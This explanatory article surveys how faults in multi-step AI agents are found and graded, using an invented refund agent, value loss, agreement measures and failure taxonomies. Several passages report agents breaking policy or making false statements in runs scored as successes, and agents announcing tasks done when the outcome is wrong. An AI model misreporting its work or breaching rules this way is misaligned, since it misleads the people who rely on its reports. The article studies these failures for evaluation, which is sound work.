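# Finding and grading faults in AI agents that act over many steps

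## Agents that act over many steps, and the words for their mistakes

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by choosing a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Examples include agents that play strategy games, answer customer complaints, book flights or repair software. When an agent's work turns out badly, someone has to find which of its decisions was wrong and what flaw in the agent caused it. Depending on their field, researchers call this fault localization, failure attribution or debugging. Finding the fault is difficult because the bad result often shows up at the end of a long series of decisions, most of which may have been fine.

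Take an invented refund agent at an online shop. For the order in question the shop's current policy allows a refund of $50. An older policy, still sitting in the shop's files, allowed $80. The agent takes six steps (a step is one action), and the full record of them in order is a run:

1. The agent reads the customer's ticket.
2. It opens a refund policy, which happens to be the outdated one.
3. It looks up the order.
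4. It skips the check that would show the policy's date.
5. It pays the customer $80 instead of $50, and nobody can reverse the payment.
6. It tells the customer that all is done.

The shop has lost $30. The agent paid out $80 at step 5, which was the right sum according to the document it had open. But that was the wrong document, brought in at step 2, and step 4 was the last easy chance to notice. A manager could reasonably call any of these three steps the mistake.

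### Sequential environments

A program that sorts photographs handles each one separately, so mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't change the next photograph. The refund agent works in a sequential decision-making environment, where an action can change every situation that comes later.

The usual mathematical description of an agent acting over many steps is the Markov decision process, set out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step *t*, the agent receives the state of its environment, S<sub>t</sub>, and selects an action, A<sub>t</sub>. The environment then returns a numerical reward, R<sub>t+1</sub>, and a new state, S<sub>t+1</sub>. A run is the sequence S<sub>0</sub>, A<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub> and so on. The function *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability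 that state *s′* follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat and a person has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of -3. Suppose two robots search on a low battery, and one comes back while the other ends up stranded. They made the same decision, so a fair grade would depend on how much that decision lowered the chance of success (its value loss), and not on each robot's luck.

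Results also come late. For a chess-playing agent, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. If the agent blunders on move 12 and loses about thirty moves later, it receives the −1 only at the end, with nothing to indicate which move was at fault.

Most agents in practical use also cannot see the whole state. *ProgAgent* (2026) treats the databases, files and tools that an agent works with as part of the state, while the agent gets only an observation at each turn, such as the text that a tool returns. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. In the refund run, the policy in force is part of the state, and the text of the old policy is an observation. An agent can reason sensibly from its observations and still be wrong about the state. Whether it should have looked further is a separate question, which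 comes up at step 4.

An action can also fail to do what it should. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time. The rest of the time, network delay or a system error leaves the lights on.

### Two agents and the records they leave

Research on finding faults uses two kinds of agent. The older kind learns a game by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) uses one that plays a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce troops, the troops march down two lanes, and each player tries to destroy the other's bases. A game has at most 40 decision points.

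At each decision point, this agent lists the actions it could take and uses a neural network to keep the 20 most promising. It does the same for its opponent's replies, keeping 10. A second network predicts the state that each pair of actions would lead to. The agent then looks one level further ahead with fewer actions, and a third network estimates how the game would end from each of the resulting states. The agent picks its move by working backwards, assuming the opponent will choose its own best reply. This process leaves a replay of the game, which anyone who knows the game can watch, and the search tree, which contains the predicted states and win probabilities.

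The newer sort is a language model, a program trained on a lot of text to produce more text, connected to tools such as a database query or a payment system. The harness is the software that passes text and tool calls between the model and its tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes these agents with the same Markov decision processes used for games, so one vocabulary can cover both sorts.

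A language-model agent leaves behind mostly text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step of this record as holding the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took and the observation that came back. Runs that resolve a software issue often exceed 40 steps, and a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. The record also has to be distinguished from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

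The search tree is more reliable evidence of an agent's reasoning than a language model's written reasoning is. The tree is the calculation that produced the move, so an impossible prediction in it is a mistake in the agent's reasoning. A language model's written reasoning is part of its output. It is often informative, but the model may have acted on something it never wrote down.

### Failure and fault

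Software engineers have long separated the visible misbehaviour of a program from the flaw that causes it. Ammann and Offutt, in *Why Do We Test Software?*, compare the two to a patient's symptoms and the ailment behind them. They call the symptom a failure and the ailment a fault, and they put a third thing in between, the error, which is a wrong internal state like high blood pressure. ("Bug", they complain, gets used for all three.)

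Their example is a short program that should count the zeros in a list but starts from the second item instead of the first. Given the list 2, 7, 0, it returns 1, which is correct, but given 0, 2, 7, it returns 0, which is wrong. The fault and the error are present both times, since the program always starts in the wrong place. Only the second list produces a failure, so a tester who tried only the first would have passed the program.

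*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until it causes an error, and notes that many errors never reach the outside of the system. It defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Anyone can see a failure by comparing what the system did with a specification, but a fault is someone's diagnosis, which can be mistaken.

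Khanna and colleagues extend the terms "fault" and "failure" to agents. They define a failure as a decision, visible to the user, that is inadequate by that user's standards, and a fault as the erroneous reasoning behind it. Their definition replaces the written specification with the judgment of a person who knows the domain, so two users can disagree about whether a failure occurred without either being confused. It also applies to single decisions, so a bad move in a game is a failure even if the agent recovers and wins. Other researchers use "failure" for a bad final result, which causes confusion. In what follows, "failure" means a bad decision, and "failed run" means a run that ends badly.

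Anyone can identify some faults by checking them against the rules of the game. In one case, the StarCraft agent predicted that its enemy would have two units of a certain troop type in the next round, though the enemy had one building for that type and each building makes one unit per round. In another, it predicted that a base's health would rise over time, which the game does not allow.

In the refund agent's case, the $80 payment is clearly a failure, but the record of this one run fits several possible faults. The agent may take whichever policy it opens first to be the current one. That fault would be present on every ticket, but the refund would still be right whenever the old and new policies happened to give the same amount, just as the faulty program counts correctly when the list does not begin with a zero. Alternatively, the search tool in the harness may list the old policy first,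 or the agent's instructions may never mention that policies have dates.

### What a pass mark leaves out

The most common way to assess an agent is to give it a set of tasks and report the share it completes. This overall success rate is of limited help to someone deciding whether to use the agent, because they need to know in which circumstances it goes wrong. Khanna and colleagues imagine such a user, Pat, who might be a test pilot working out when a human should override the AI in a new aircraft.

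Suppose one agent always succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other ten, while a second agent succeeds at every task nine times in ten. Both score 90%, but only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to hand to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times, finding its success rate *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. With enough runs, the first agent gets 1 and the second 0.64. They applied this measure to 15 models with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found low consistency for all of them. They also observe that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

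A successful run can also contain bad decisions. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test with airline and retail tasks. They used an LLM judge (a language model that assesses another's work) to look for policy breaches, false statements and disregard of the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one of these faults, depending on the model and task area. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% to 61%, but Kimi led 27% to 16% when runs with these faults no longer counted as successes. The team read all 131 flagged airline successes and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms were few, but reading flagged runs cannot reveal what the judge missed.

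How alarming such figures are depends on what counts as a violation, and Cao and colleagues count trivial violations the same as grave ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 runs that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One type of breach was doing arithmetic in the text when the rules required a calculator tool. In the example given, the agent added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507. A strict auditor would call this a failure, though most customers would not, and Khanna and colleagues' definition allows either judgment.

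The $80 refund might well pass an illustrative evaluation that Anthropic sketches for a refund agent. Its checks include a resolved ticket, a processed refund and an amount of no more than $100, and the payment at step 5 satisfies all three. The agent's response would also pass a check that it is based on the policy the agent fetched, even though that policy is out of date. The example is plausible, since Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

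### Scoring the search for faults

When pass marks are not enough, a person or program, called the evaluator, has to examine the runs themselves. Evaluators also make mistakes, so researchers score them by comparing their reports with an answer key, a list of the faults that are in the runs (or that experts believe are there).

Recall is the share of the real faults that the evaluator reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real faults. Suppose there are ten refund runs of six steps each, and every run contains one fault. An evaluator files eight reports, and four of them match four different faults. Its recall is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and its precision is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. An evaluator that flags all 60 steps has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 17%, while one that reports only a single obvious fault has a precision of 100%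 and a recall of 10%.

The answer key usually comes from people, so it matters whether they agree. Suppose two raters each go through 100 steps and mark 10 as faulty, but only 5 of those are the same steps. They agree on these 5 and on the 85 steps that neither marked, which makes 90% agreement and sounds excellent. Yet two people who each marked 10 steps at random would agree about 82% of the time, simply because most steps go unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, corrects for this:

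κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. The two raters get (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The Jaccard index ignores the steps that neither rater marked and divides the 5 shared marks by the 15 steps that at least one of them marked, which gives 33%. Readers need to know which measure was used, because the same two raters can score 90%, 0.44 or 33%. Khanna and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 80.6% for two researchers who graded the same fifth of their data. Raters who agree closely can still be wrong, since they may share a misunderstanding.

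The 82% in that example is a baseline, a result to compare a score with to see whether the score reflects any skill. Fault-finding scores badly need one. Suppose a program names the faulty step correctly in 40% of runs. A random guess would be right 2% of the time if every run has 50 steps and 17% of the time if every run has six, so the program easily beats guessing in both cases. But suppose that refund agents mostly go wrong when they pick a document, so the answer key names step 2 in half of the runs. Then a rule that always answers "step 2", without reading anything, scores 50% and beats the program.

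When people evaluate an agent, the baseline can be another group of people. Khanna and colleagues tested whether a structured debriefing called after-action review helps users find an agent's faults. They gave a second group the same game and explanations without the debriefing, and compared the two groups' scores.

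## When a decision is a fault, and how serious it is

Whoever writes an answer key has to decide which of an agent's decisions belong in it. A run can end badly after a string of sensible decisions, so results alone can't settle this, even though they are easy to see. How bad each decision was also matters, because nobody can fix everything at once. As before, a bad decision counts as a failure and the flaw behind it as a fault, though some researchers call the decision itself a fault or a bug.

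### Bad decisions and bad luck

A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result. The refund agent could end up in any of the four combinations:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | It checks the policy's date, finds the current policy and pays $50. | It does the same, but the payment system glitches and sends the $50 twice. |
| **Bad decision** | It skips the date check, but both policies happen to allow $50. | It skips the date check and pays $80 instead of $50. |

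Anyone who grades by results will blame the agent for the double payment and will miss the skipped check whenever the two policies agree. Cao and colleagues call a task completed by breaking the rules a "corrupt success", and the flagged τ-bench runs described earlier are examples.

In robotics, sensible commands often fail for physical reasons. In *MAGMA-GEN*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) study robots in which a language model picks from a menu of skills, such as taking an object or closing a door, and other software moves the arm. They call an action invalid if it is inconsistent with the task's current goal and rules, and they count only invalid actions as decision errors. A valid action can still fail by chance. Suppose the model orders the arm to pick up a cup and the gripper slips. That order was valid, but if the model then orders the arm to put the cup on a shelf, as though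 the arm were holding it, the second order is a decision error.

The record of a run shows feedback, such as a failed grasp, but not whether the action was valid, because the same feedback can follow a good order or a bad one. Bernat and colleagues therefore treat any diagnosis as a guess until they have tested it by rerunning the task from the action in question.

Decisions are harder to grade when the agent sees only part of the state. Suppose the shop's search tool lists two refund policies without dates, and the agent opens the top one, which is out of date. This was a bad choice given the true state, but as good as the alternative given what the agent could see. Skipping the date check at step 4 was bad by either standard, because the agent could easily have done it. Someone who wants to know how well the agent reasons should go by what it could see. If the goal is fewer wrong refunds,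 it is probably better to go by the true state, because that also draws attention to the search tool.

### Value loss

Reinforcement learning offers a way to say how bad a decision was. Suppose that every run either succeeds or does not. The measure needs two quantities:

- V(s<sub>t</sub>) is the chance of success from the state s<sub>t</sub>, just before the agent acts at step *t*.
- Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) is the chance of success once the agent has chosen the action a<sub>t</sub> in that state.

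The value loss at step *t* is V(s<sub>t</sub>) − Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). Researchers more often use Q − V, which they call the advantage. V and Q both depend on who makes the remaining decisions.

Q averages over everything the environment might do in response, which keeps luck out of the grade. Suppose the gripper holds the cup 90% of the time, and the task succeeds 80% of the time after a firm grip and 50% of the time after a slip. Then Q for the order to grasp is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. If the model always gives that order in this position, V is also 0.77 and the value loss is zero. When the gripper slips, the chance of success falls from 0.77 to 0.50, and the whole 0.27 drop is bad luck. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) similarly divides the result of an entire run into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part outside its control. In its opening example, two people each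 buy a lottery ticket and one wins a million dollars. The win is all luck because their choices of numbers had the same expected reward.

In the refund run, every action has a predictable effect (opening a document always opens it), so the chance of success after a step equals Q for that step. Suppose the same agent carries on, and its chance of success is 0.90 before step 2, 0.60 after it, 0.20 after step 4 and 0 after step 5. The chance is still 0.20 after step 4 because the agent sometimes rereads the policy before paying. The table gives the value loss at each step under this assumption and two others. All the figures are invented.

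| Step | Same agent continues | Perfect agent takes over | Competent human takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Opens the outdated policy | 0.90 − 0.60 = **0.30** | 1 − 1 = **0** | 0.98 − 0.90 = **0.08** |
| 4. Skips the date check | 0.60 − 0.20 = **0.40** | 1 − 1 = **0** | 0.90 − 0.70 = **0.20** |
| 5. Pays $80 | 0.20 − 0 = **0.20** | 1 − 0 = **1** | 0.70 − 0 = **0.70** |

Both columns describe the same run but assume that a different agent continues it. If the same agent continues, the worst decision is skipping the check at step 4. A perfect agent would go back and check the date at any time before the payment, so its chance of success stays at 1 until step 5, where the whole loss occurs.

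### Who takes over

Assuming a perfect successor makes the grade independent of any particular agent's weaknesses. The grade shows when success became impossible, which helps a manager decide where to require human approval. It is much less useful to an engineer, because steps 2 and 4 get a grade of zero even though the agent went astray there.

Assuming that the same agent continues gives a better forecast of what will happen in use and is the easiest version to estimate. Bernat and colleagues estimate it by restoring the simulator to the state in question, taking the action, letting the current model carry on several times, and counting how often it completes that stage of the task.

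This version understates the faults of agents that make the same mistake every time, because V is an average over the actions that the agent might take. The 0.90 before step 2 could come from an agent that opens the current policy three times in four and then always succeeds, and otherwise opens the old one and succeeds 60% of the time: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90. A worse agent that opens the old policy every time has a 0.60 chance of success both before and after step 2, so its value loss at that step is zero. Comparing the action with the best one available, instead of with the agent's own average, fixes this. The loss from opening the old policy is then 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for both agents, provided the worse one would also always succeed with the current policy. Bernat and colleagues do something similar when they build training data, keeping the action with the highest success rate among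 those they tried.

When the agent works under supervision, the natural successor is a competent human, such as a test pilot who has to know when to override an aircraft's AI. In the table, the human would probably notice the old date but might not, so the early steps are still partly to blame. Deciding which human to assume is hard, because a clerk who approves 300 refunds a day will catch less than an auditor who reads one file closely, and few evaluators have measured how much either catches.

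For debugging, comparing the same agent with its best available action seems most sensible. But all of these versions have a more basic problem: outside games, hardly anyone knows the values. Chess programs can give a good estimate for almost any position. The StarCraft agent that Khanna and colleagues used also estimates the probability of winning from each position, but the estimate comes from one of the agent's own networks, which may be faulty. A refund desk has no such program, and nobody can return a customer interaction to an earlier state to try a different action. Bernat and colleagues list the need for a restorable simulator among the limits of their method.

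Even with a simulator, the estimates are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.60, an estimate from ten reruns has a standard error of about 0.15, far too large to tell a loss of 0.30 from a loss of 0.40. In most practical work, then, evaluators estimate value loss by judgment, and two evaluators who have different successors in mind will disagree about the same run.

### Positions that are already lost

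Researchers who test action policies, the rules an agent uses to choose an action in each state, have worked on a related problem. Earlier testers searched for situations in which the agent crashed or otherwise failed. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) points out that the agent is not to blame for a crash that no agent could have avoided.

They write V<sup>π</sup>(s) for the result of following the policy π from state *s*, and V\*(s) for the best result that any policy could get from there. The state is a bug if the two differ, meaning that a better policy exists. Testers can choose what "better" means, such as reaching the goal more efficiently, reaching it at all, or avoiding some disaster. A state that is already lost is not a bug, because the best possible result is as bad as the actual one. For example, the refund agent's state after step 5 is not a bug, since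 nobody can get the money back.

This definition applies to a state, and the action taken in that state may be good. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state just before is a bug, and so is the state 27 steps earlier, when the car turned a corner, because a better driver could have taken over there too.

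Steinmetz and colleagues considered a narrower definition, under which a state is a bug only if the action chosen there belongs to no optimal policy. They rejected it because an agent can pass this test in every state and still never reach its goal. For example, suppose two rooms are joined by a door, each room has its own exit, and an agent's only aim is to get out eventually. Moving to the other room is never a bad decision by the narrower definition, since a perfect agent could still leave from there. But an agent that always moves to the other room never gets out. Value loss with a perfect successor also misses this failure, because each of these moves would score zero.

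Jain and colleagues add a definition for identifying the decision responsible when the aim is to avoid disaster. They call a state safe if some policy is certain to avoid disaster from there. They call a decision a fault if the agent makes it in a safe state and it could lead to an unsafe one. A driver who speeds through a blind junction is therefore at fault even if the junction turns out to be empty.

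However, the definition doesn't account for probability, so a one-in-a-million risk makes a decision a fault just as a one-in-two risk does. Where some small risk is always present, as on most real roads, no state is strictly safe, so no decision can be a fault. The definition works best in planning problems where complete safety is achievable.

It is also hard to confirm that a state is a bug. In general, this is at least as hard as finding the best possible plan, and people tend to train neural networks for tasks where planning is too hard. Steinmetz and colleagues examined whether rough bounds on the best result could be used instead of the best plan. They proved that, with such bounds alone, confirming a bug requires finding a solution better than the agent's. Confirmation was easier for Jain and colleagues because a search could often quickly establish whether disaster was avoidable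 in their test problems.

*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a known optimum by comparing the agent with a second agent, the challenger, trained on records of the first agent's behaviour under test. The method starts both agents from the same position and reports a bug whenever the challenger earns more reward. Across five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a robot walk, it reported an average of 2,518 bugs per task. Each bug shows that better play was possible, at least when the agent and its environment behave the same way every time, as the method assumes. But any margin counted, however small, so we can infer little about severity from the total. A challenger that learned only from the agent's own records may also share its blind spots, so its failure to win doesn't show that the original agent is close to optimal, although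 He and colleagues suggest it does.

*Gimitest* (2026) uses a simpler comparison: an agent has a bug if it solves a problem but fails an easier version of it. In the pole-balancing task, the easier version starts with the pole closer to upright. The test found more than 100 such cases. A tester could take a ticket the refund agent handled correctly and make it easier by deleting the outdated policy from the files. If the agent now pays the wrong amount, it has a bug, and the tester can tell this without knowing anyone's chance of success.

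### Reversibility, harm and frequency

Value loss treats all unsuccessful runs alike. Overpaying a customer by $30 and deleting the shop's customer records both bring the chance of success to zero. When the damage is purely financial, an evaluator can multiply the value loss by the cost of failure. If a failed refund costs $30, skipping the check at step 4 has an expected cost of 0.40 × $30 = $12. But people usually grade seriousness by asking whether anyone can undo the result, who gets hurt and how often it will happen.

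The payment matters so much in the refund example because it can't be reversed. If the bank let the shop recall payments for 24 hours, a perfect agent could still correct the mistake after step 5, and the point of no return would come a day later. The recall period would help little, however, if nobody noticed the mistake in time. Jain and colleagues suggest a related measure, the number of decisions that someone would have to change to make the run safe. The refund agent needs only one change if, at step 5, it checks the date instead of paying and then acts on what it finds. An agent that ignored the date even after reading it would need more changes. This measures how hard the fault is to fix, and a fault that causes enormous damage can still be easy to fix.

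How an evaluator grades harm to others can depend on whose losses they count. The overpaid customer has no complaint. If the agent had instead paid $50 when it owed $80, the shop would be $30 better off and the customer would have lost that amount. An evaluator who works for the shop and looks only at its accounts could easily grade this mistake as less serious than the overpayment. It is arguably more serious, because the customer did not choose to use the agent and may never find out.

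One run is very little evidence of how often a fault occurs. Huo and colleagues note that a single failure may come from a genuine defect, randomness in a language model's output, conditions in the environment, or some mixture of these. Rerunning the task helps, but a mistake that occurs in one run out of 20 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten reruns. How often a fault causes damage also depends on which tasks the agent receives. If the refund agent always trusts the first policy it opens, and the old and new amounts differ on 200 tickets a month, the shop loses $6,000 a month through a fault that looks trivial on any one ticket.

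### What the published scales leave to judgment

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt at a severity scale. Annotators went through 148 runs by research and coding agents, found 841 errors, and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or a failure to follow instructions, and many of these did little harm. A count of errors alone would not have shown that failures of outside services, though rare, could be catastrophic because agents struggled to recover from them.

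Neither the annotation rubric nor the prompt for LLM judges explains what separates the three severity levels. In one published example, a service refuses a request because the agent has made too many, which leads to failure, and the error is rated medium. In another, the model remarks without evidence that a variable does not seem to contain file paths, and the error is rated high. Both ratings may be right if the unsupported remark misdirected the rest of the run. But a reader can't tell whether the annotators were grading the effect on the run, the effect on the user or the quality of the reasoning.

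Deshpande and colleagues score harm separately, giving each run a security grade from 1 to 5. The grade covers unsafe code and any access that could damage the user's personal affairs, finances or reputation, but not harm to third parties. The levels also mix harm with frequency. An agent that "rarely engages in unsafe behaviors" gets a 4, which the rubric labels secure, so an agent whose only unsafe act was to empty a bank account could still get a 4. Every model that Deshpande and colleagues tested as a judge matched the human security scores perfectly, including one that located no errors. This is probably because the tasks gave the agents few chances to hurt anyone, which means the scale has not been tested much.

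When steps are scored numerically, someone still has to decide which scores count as failures and when those failures fail the whole run. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), language models score each step from 1 to 5 on qualities such as sound reasoning, and a step passes if it reaches a chosen threshold. By default, one failed step fails the run, but users can choose other rules, such as failing a run only when the share of failed steps exceeds some limit. If the skipped check is the only failure among the refund agent's six steps, the run fails under the default rule but passes under a 25% limit, because only about 17% of its steps failed. Both rules give failed steps equal weight, so a skipped check counts the same as a misplaced comma if both fall below their thresholds.

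Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, grade by reversibility alone. Their annotators marked every failure in 170 failed runs and then chose one critical failure in each. The paper describes this as the first unrecoverable failure, and also as the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. These descriptions can pick out different steps. The refund agent did not recover from opening the wrong policy at step 2, but recovery was possible until it paid at step 5. The choice between a perfect successor and the actual agent has come back in the wording of a definition. (Rules for choosing one step per run have further problems of their own.)

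Non-critical failures get no grade. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, the annotators marked 295 failures, of which 251 were not critical. If one of the agents had sent an insulting email and then resumed progress on the task, the email would be among the 251.

Each critical failure also gets one of nine categories. Five describe mistakes by the agent: ignoring its instructions or plan, inventing information, making a malformed tool call, misreading a tool's output, and planning for the wrong goal. The other four cover users who give too little information, requests that no tool can fulfil, safety blocks, and system outages. By the paper's percentages, these four account for roughly a quarter of the critical failures, so even a carefully prepared list of agent failures contains many that the agent may not have caused.

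In the refund run, the choice of category depends on facts outside the record. If the shop told the agent to check dates, step 4 is a failure to follow instructions. If nobody mentioned dates, the closest category may be missing information, which Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* explains as cases where the agent could not proceed without it. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because the refund agent's fault was that it proceeded without checking the dates.

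The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, has no severity levels. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises it as 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. The collection behind it has grown to 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The taxonomy is good for showing which kinds of failure are common in a system, but it is easy to misread as a list of the ones that matter most.

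*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives evidence against that reading. It applied MAST to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification, which means approving a wrong result, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. It is clearly associated with failure, but half of the second model's successful runs also contained it, so the label alone cannot show how much damage a particular instance did.

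Frequencies from MAST also need careful interpretation. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the figures for individual kinds of failure because they differ between revisions of the taxonomy. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps can occur only when agents share one process, not when each agent keeps its own context. Barke and colleagues ran their tool on 1,022 MAST runs, and in 7.6% of them it chose a category that MAST does not have. A system can therefore score zero for some kind of failure because it never happened, it could not happen, or MAST has no category for it.

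## The decisive step, or which decision caused the failure

An engineer given a list of nine faulty steps still doesn't know where to start. Much research on agents therefore looks for a single step to blame for a failed run, called the decisive step, the critical step or the root cause. Barke and colleagues' "critical failure" is one version of this idea, and its two descriptions matched different steps in the refund run. Many other studies use a definition written for teams of language-model agents. That definition is precise enough to examine part by part, and each part depends on an assumption that is false for some runs.

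### The definition

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, start from a failed run and a step at which some agent made a mistake. They replace the mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and correct whatever follows. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, they blame the earliest. In symbols:

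- τ is the run. Z(τ) is its result, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.
- (*i*, *t*) is a mistake that agent *i* makes at step *t*. The mistaken action is a<sub>t</sub>, and the correct action that replaces it is ã<sub>t</sub>.
- I<sub>(i,t)</sub> is the intervention, meaning the replacement together with the corrections to later steps. It turns τ into a new run, τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>.
- Δ<sub>i,t</sub>(τ) is 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0, so that the intervention turns failure into success. Otherwise it is 0.
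- C(τ) is the set of all mistakes for which Δ<sub>i,t</sub>(τ) = 1. The answer, (*i*\*, *t*\*), is the member of C(τ) with the smallest *t*.

The definition works well on an example in *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), taken from Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset. A team of agents has to count the films that two rankings share. At step 12 one agent fetches a table. At step 16 another agent misreads the domestic top ten, including the eleventh film instead of *Demon Slayer*, which is in both rankings. At step 19 the team answers five instead of six. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would fix the answer, so step 16, the earlier one, is the decisive step under the definition.

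In the refund run, three mistakes pass the test. The agent could have opened the current policy at step 2, checked the date at step 4, or paid $50 at step 5. C(τ) therefore contains steps 2, 4 and 5, and the decisive step is step 2.

Researchers still use this definition with little change. Deng and colleagues restate it, and Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *ReCast* (2026), likewise look for the earliest step responsible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which only one early decision introduces the fatal error. The definition depends on four premises:

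1. A correct action was available at the mistaken step, and the evaluator can tell what it was.
2. It is fair to assume that everything after the correction goes right.
3. One step can carry the blame.
4. When several steps qualify, the earliest is the main cause.

### What the agent should have done

The correct action at step 16 of the film task is obvious, because the agent had the right table and misread it. Other tasks have several good solutions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) describes two analysts reading the same failed run. One expects the agents to search the web first, while the other accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps. Even expert annotators differed in their perspectives in up to about 60% of cases.

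In and colleagues propose that evaluators report a set of steps, with a reason for each, instead of a single step. They recommend first fixing any step that every annotator marks. A step that just one annotator marks may be a mistake only if the agent was supposed to follow a particular strategy.

The correct action also depends on what the agent could have known. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its language model to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and still went wrong. If the shop's search tool shows the date of each policy, that is step 2. If the tool hides the dates, opening the old policy was a reasonable guess, and the decisive step is step 4. Zhang and colleagues' formula can't be used to choose between these steps, because it starts from an existing list of mistakes.

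Sometimes no correct action exists, because nobody could have completed the task. C(τ) is then empty and the run has no decisive step. The labelling guidelines for Who&When required annotators to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so the answer key can contain a decisive step for a run that has none.

### What happens after the correction

Taken literally, the definition can pick a mistake that had nothing to do with the failure, because it assumes that later steps go right. Suppose the refund agent also misspelled the customer's name in an internal note at step 1. If we correct the spelling and everything that follows, the shop pays $50 and the run succeeds, so step 1 counts as decisive. As long as a run can still be saved, correcting all the later steps will save it, whatever happens at the step in question. The literal definition therefore picks the first mistake of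 any kind, provided it comes no later than the point of no return.

Nobody applies the formula that way. Annotators look for a mistake that led to the bad result, which is the causal judgment the formula was supposed to replace. Some newer work makes more of that judgment explicit. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) excludes errors that the agents repaired before the end and requires the chosen error to be relevant to the failed result. *SearchAuditor* (2026) first identifies what went wrong, then looks for the earliest decision that established it. Correcting that decision must leave a correct result attainable "under competent continuation", which is a weaker requirement than perfect continuation.

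Another option is to let the same agent carry on after the correction. This rules out the misspelling as a cause, because fixing it leaves the agent as likely as before to open the wrong policy. But it can also rule out real causes. Suppose the refund agent would open the old policy at step 3, instead of looking up the order, if it were stopped from opening it at step 2. Changing step 2 alone would make no difference, so step 2 would look harmless.

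Philosophers call this preemption, a standard problem in the study of actual causation, or what caused a particular event. The simplest test, common in law, is the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the usual counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it caused the bottle to break.

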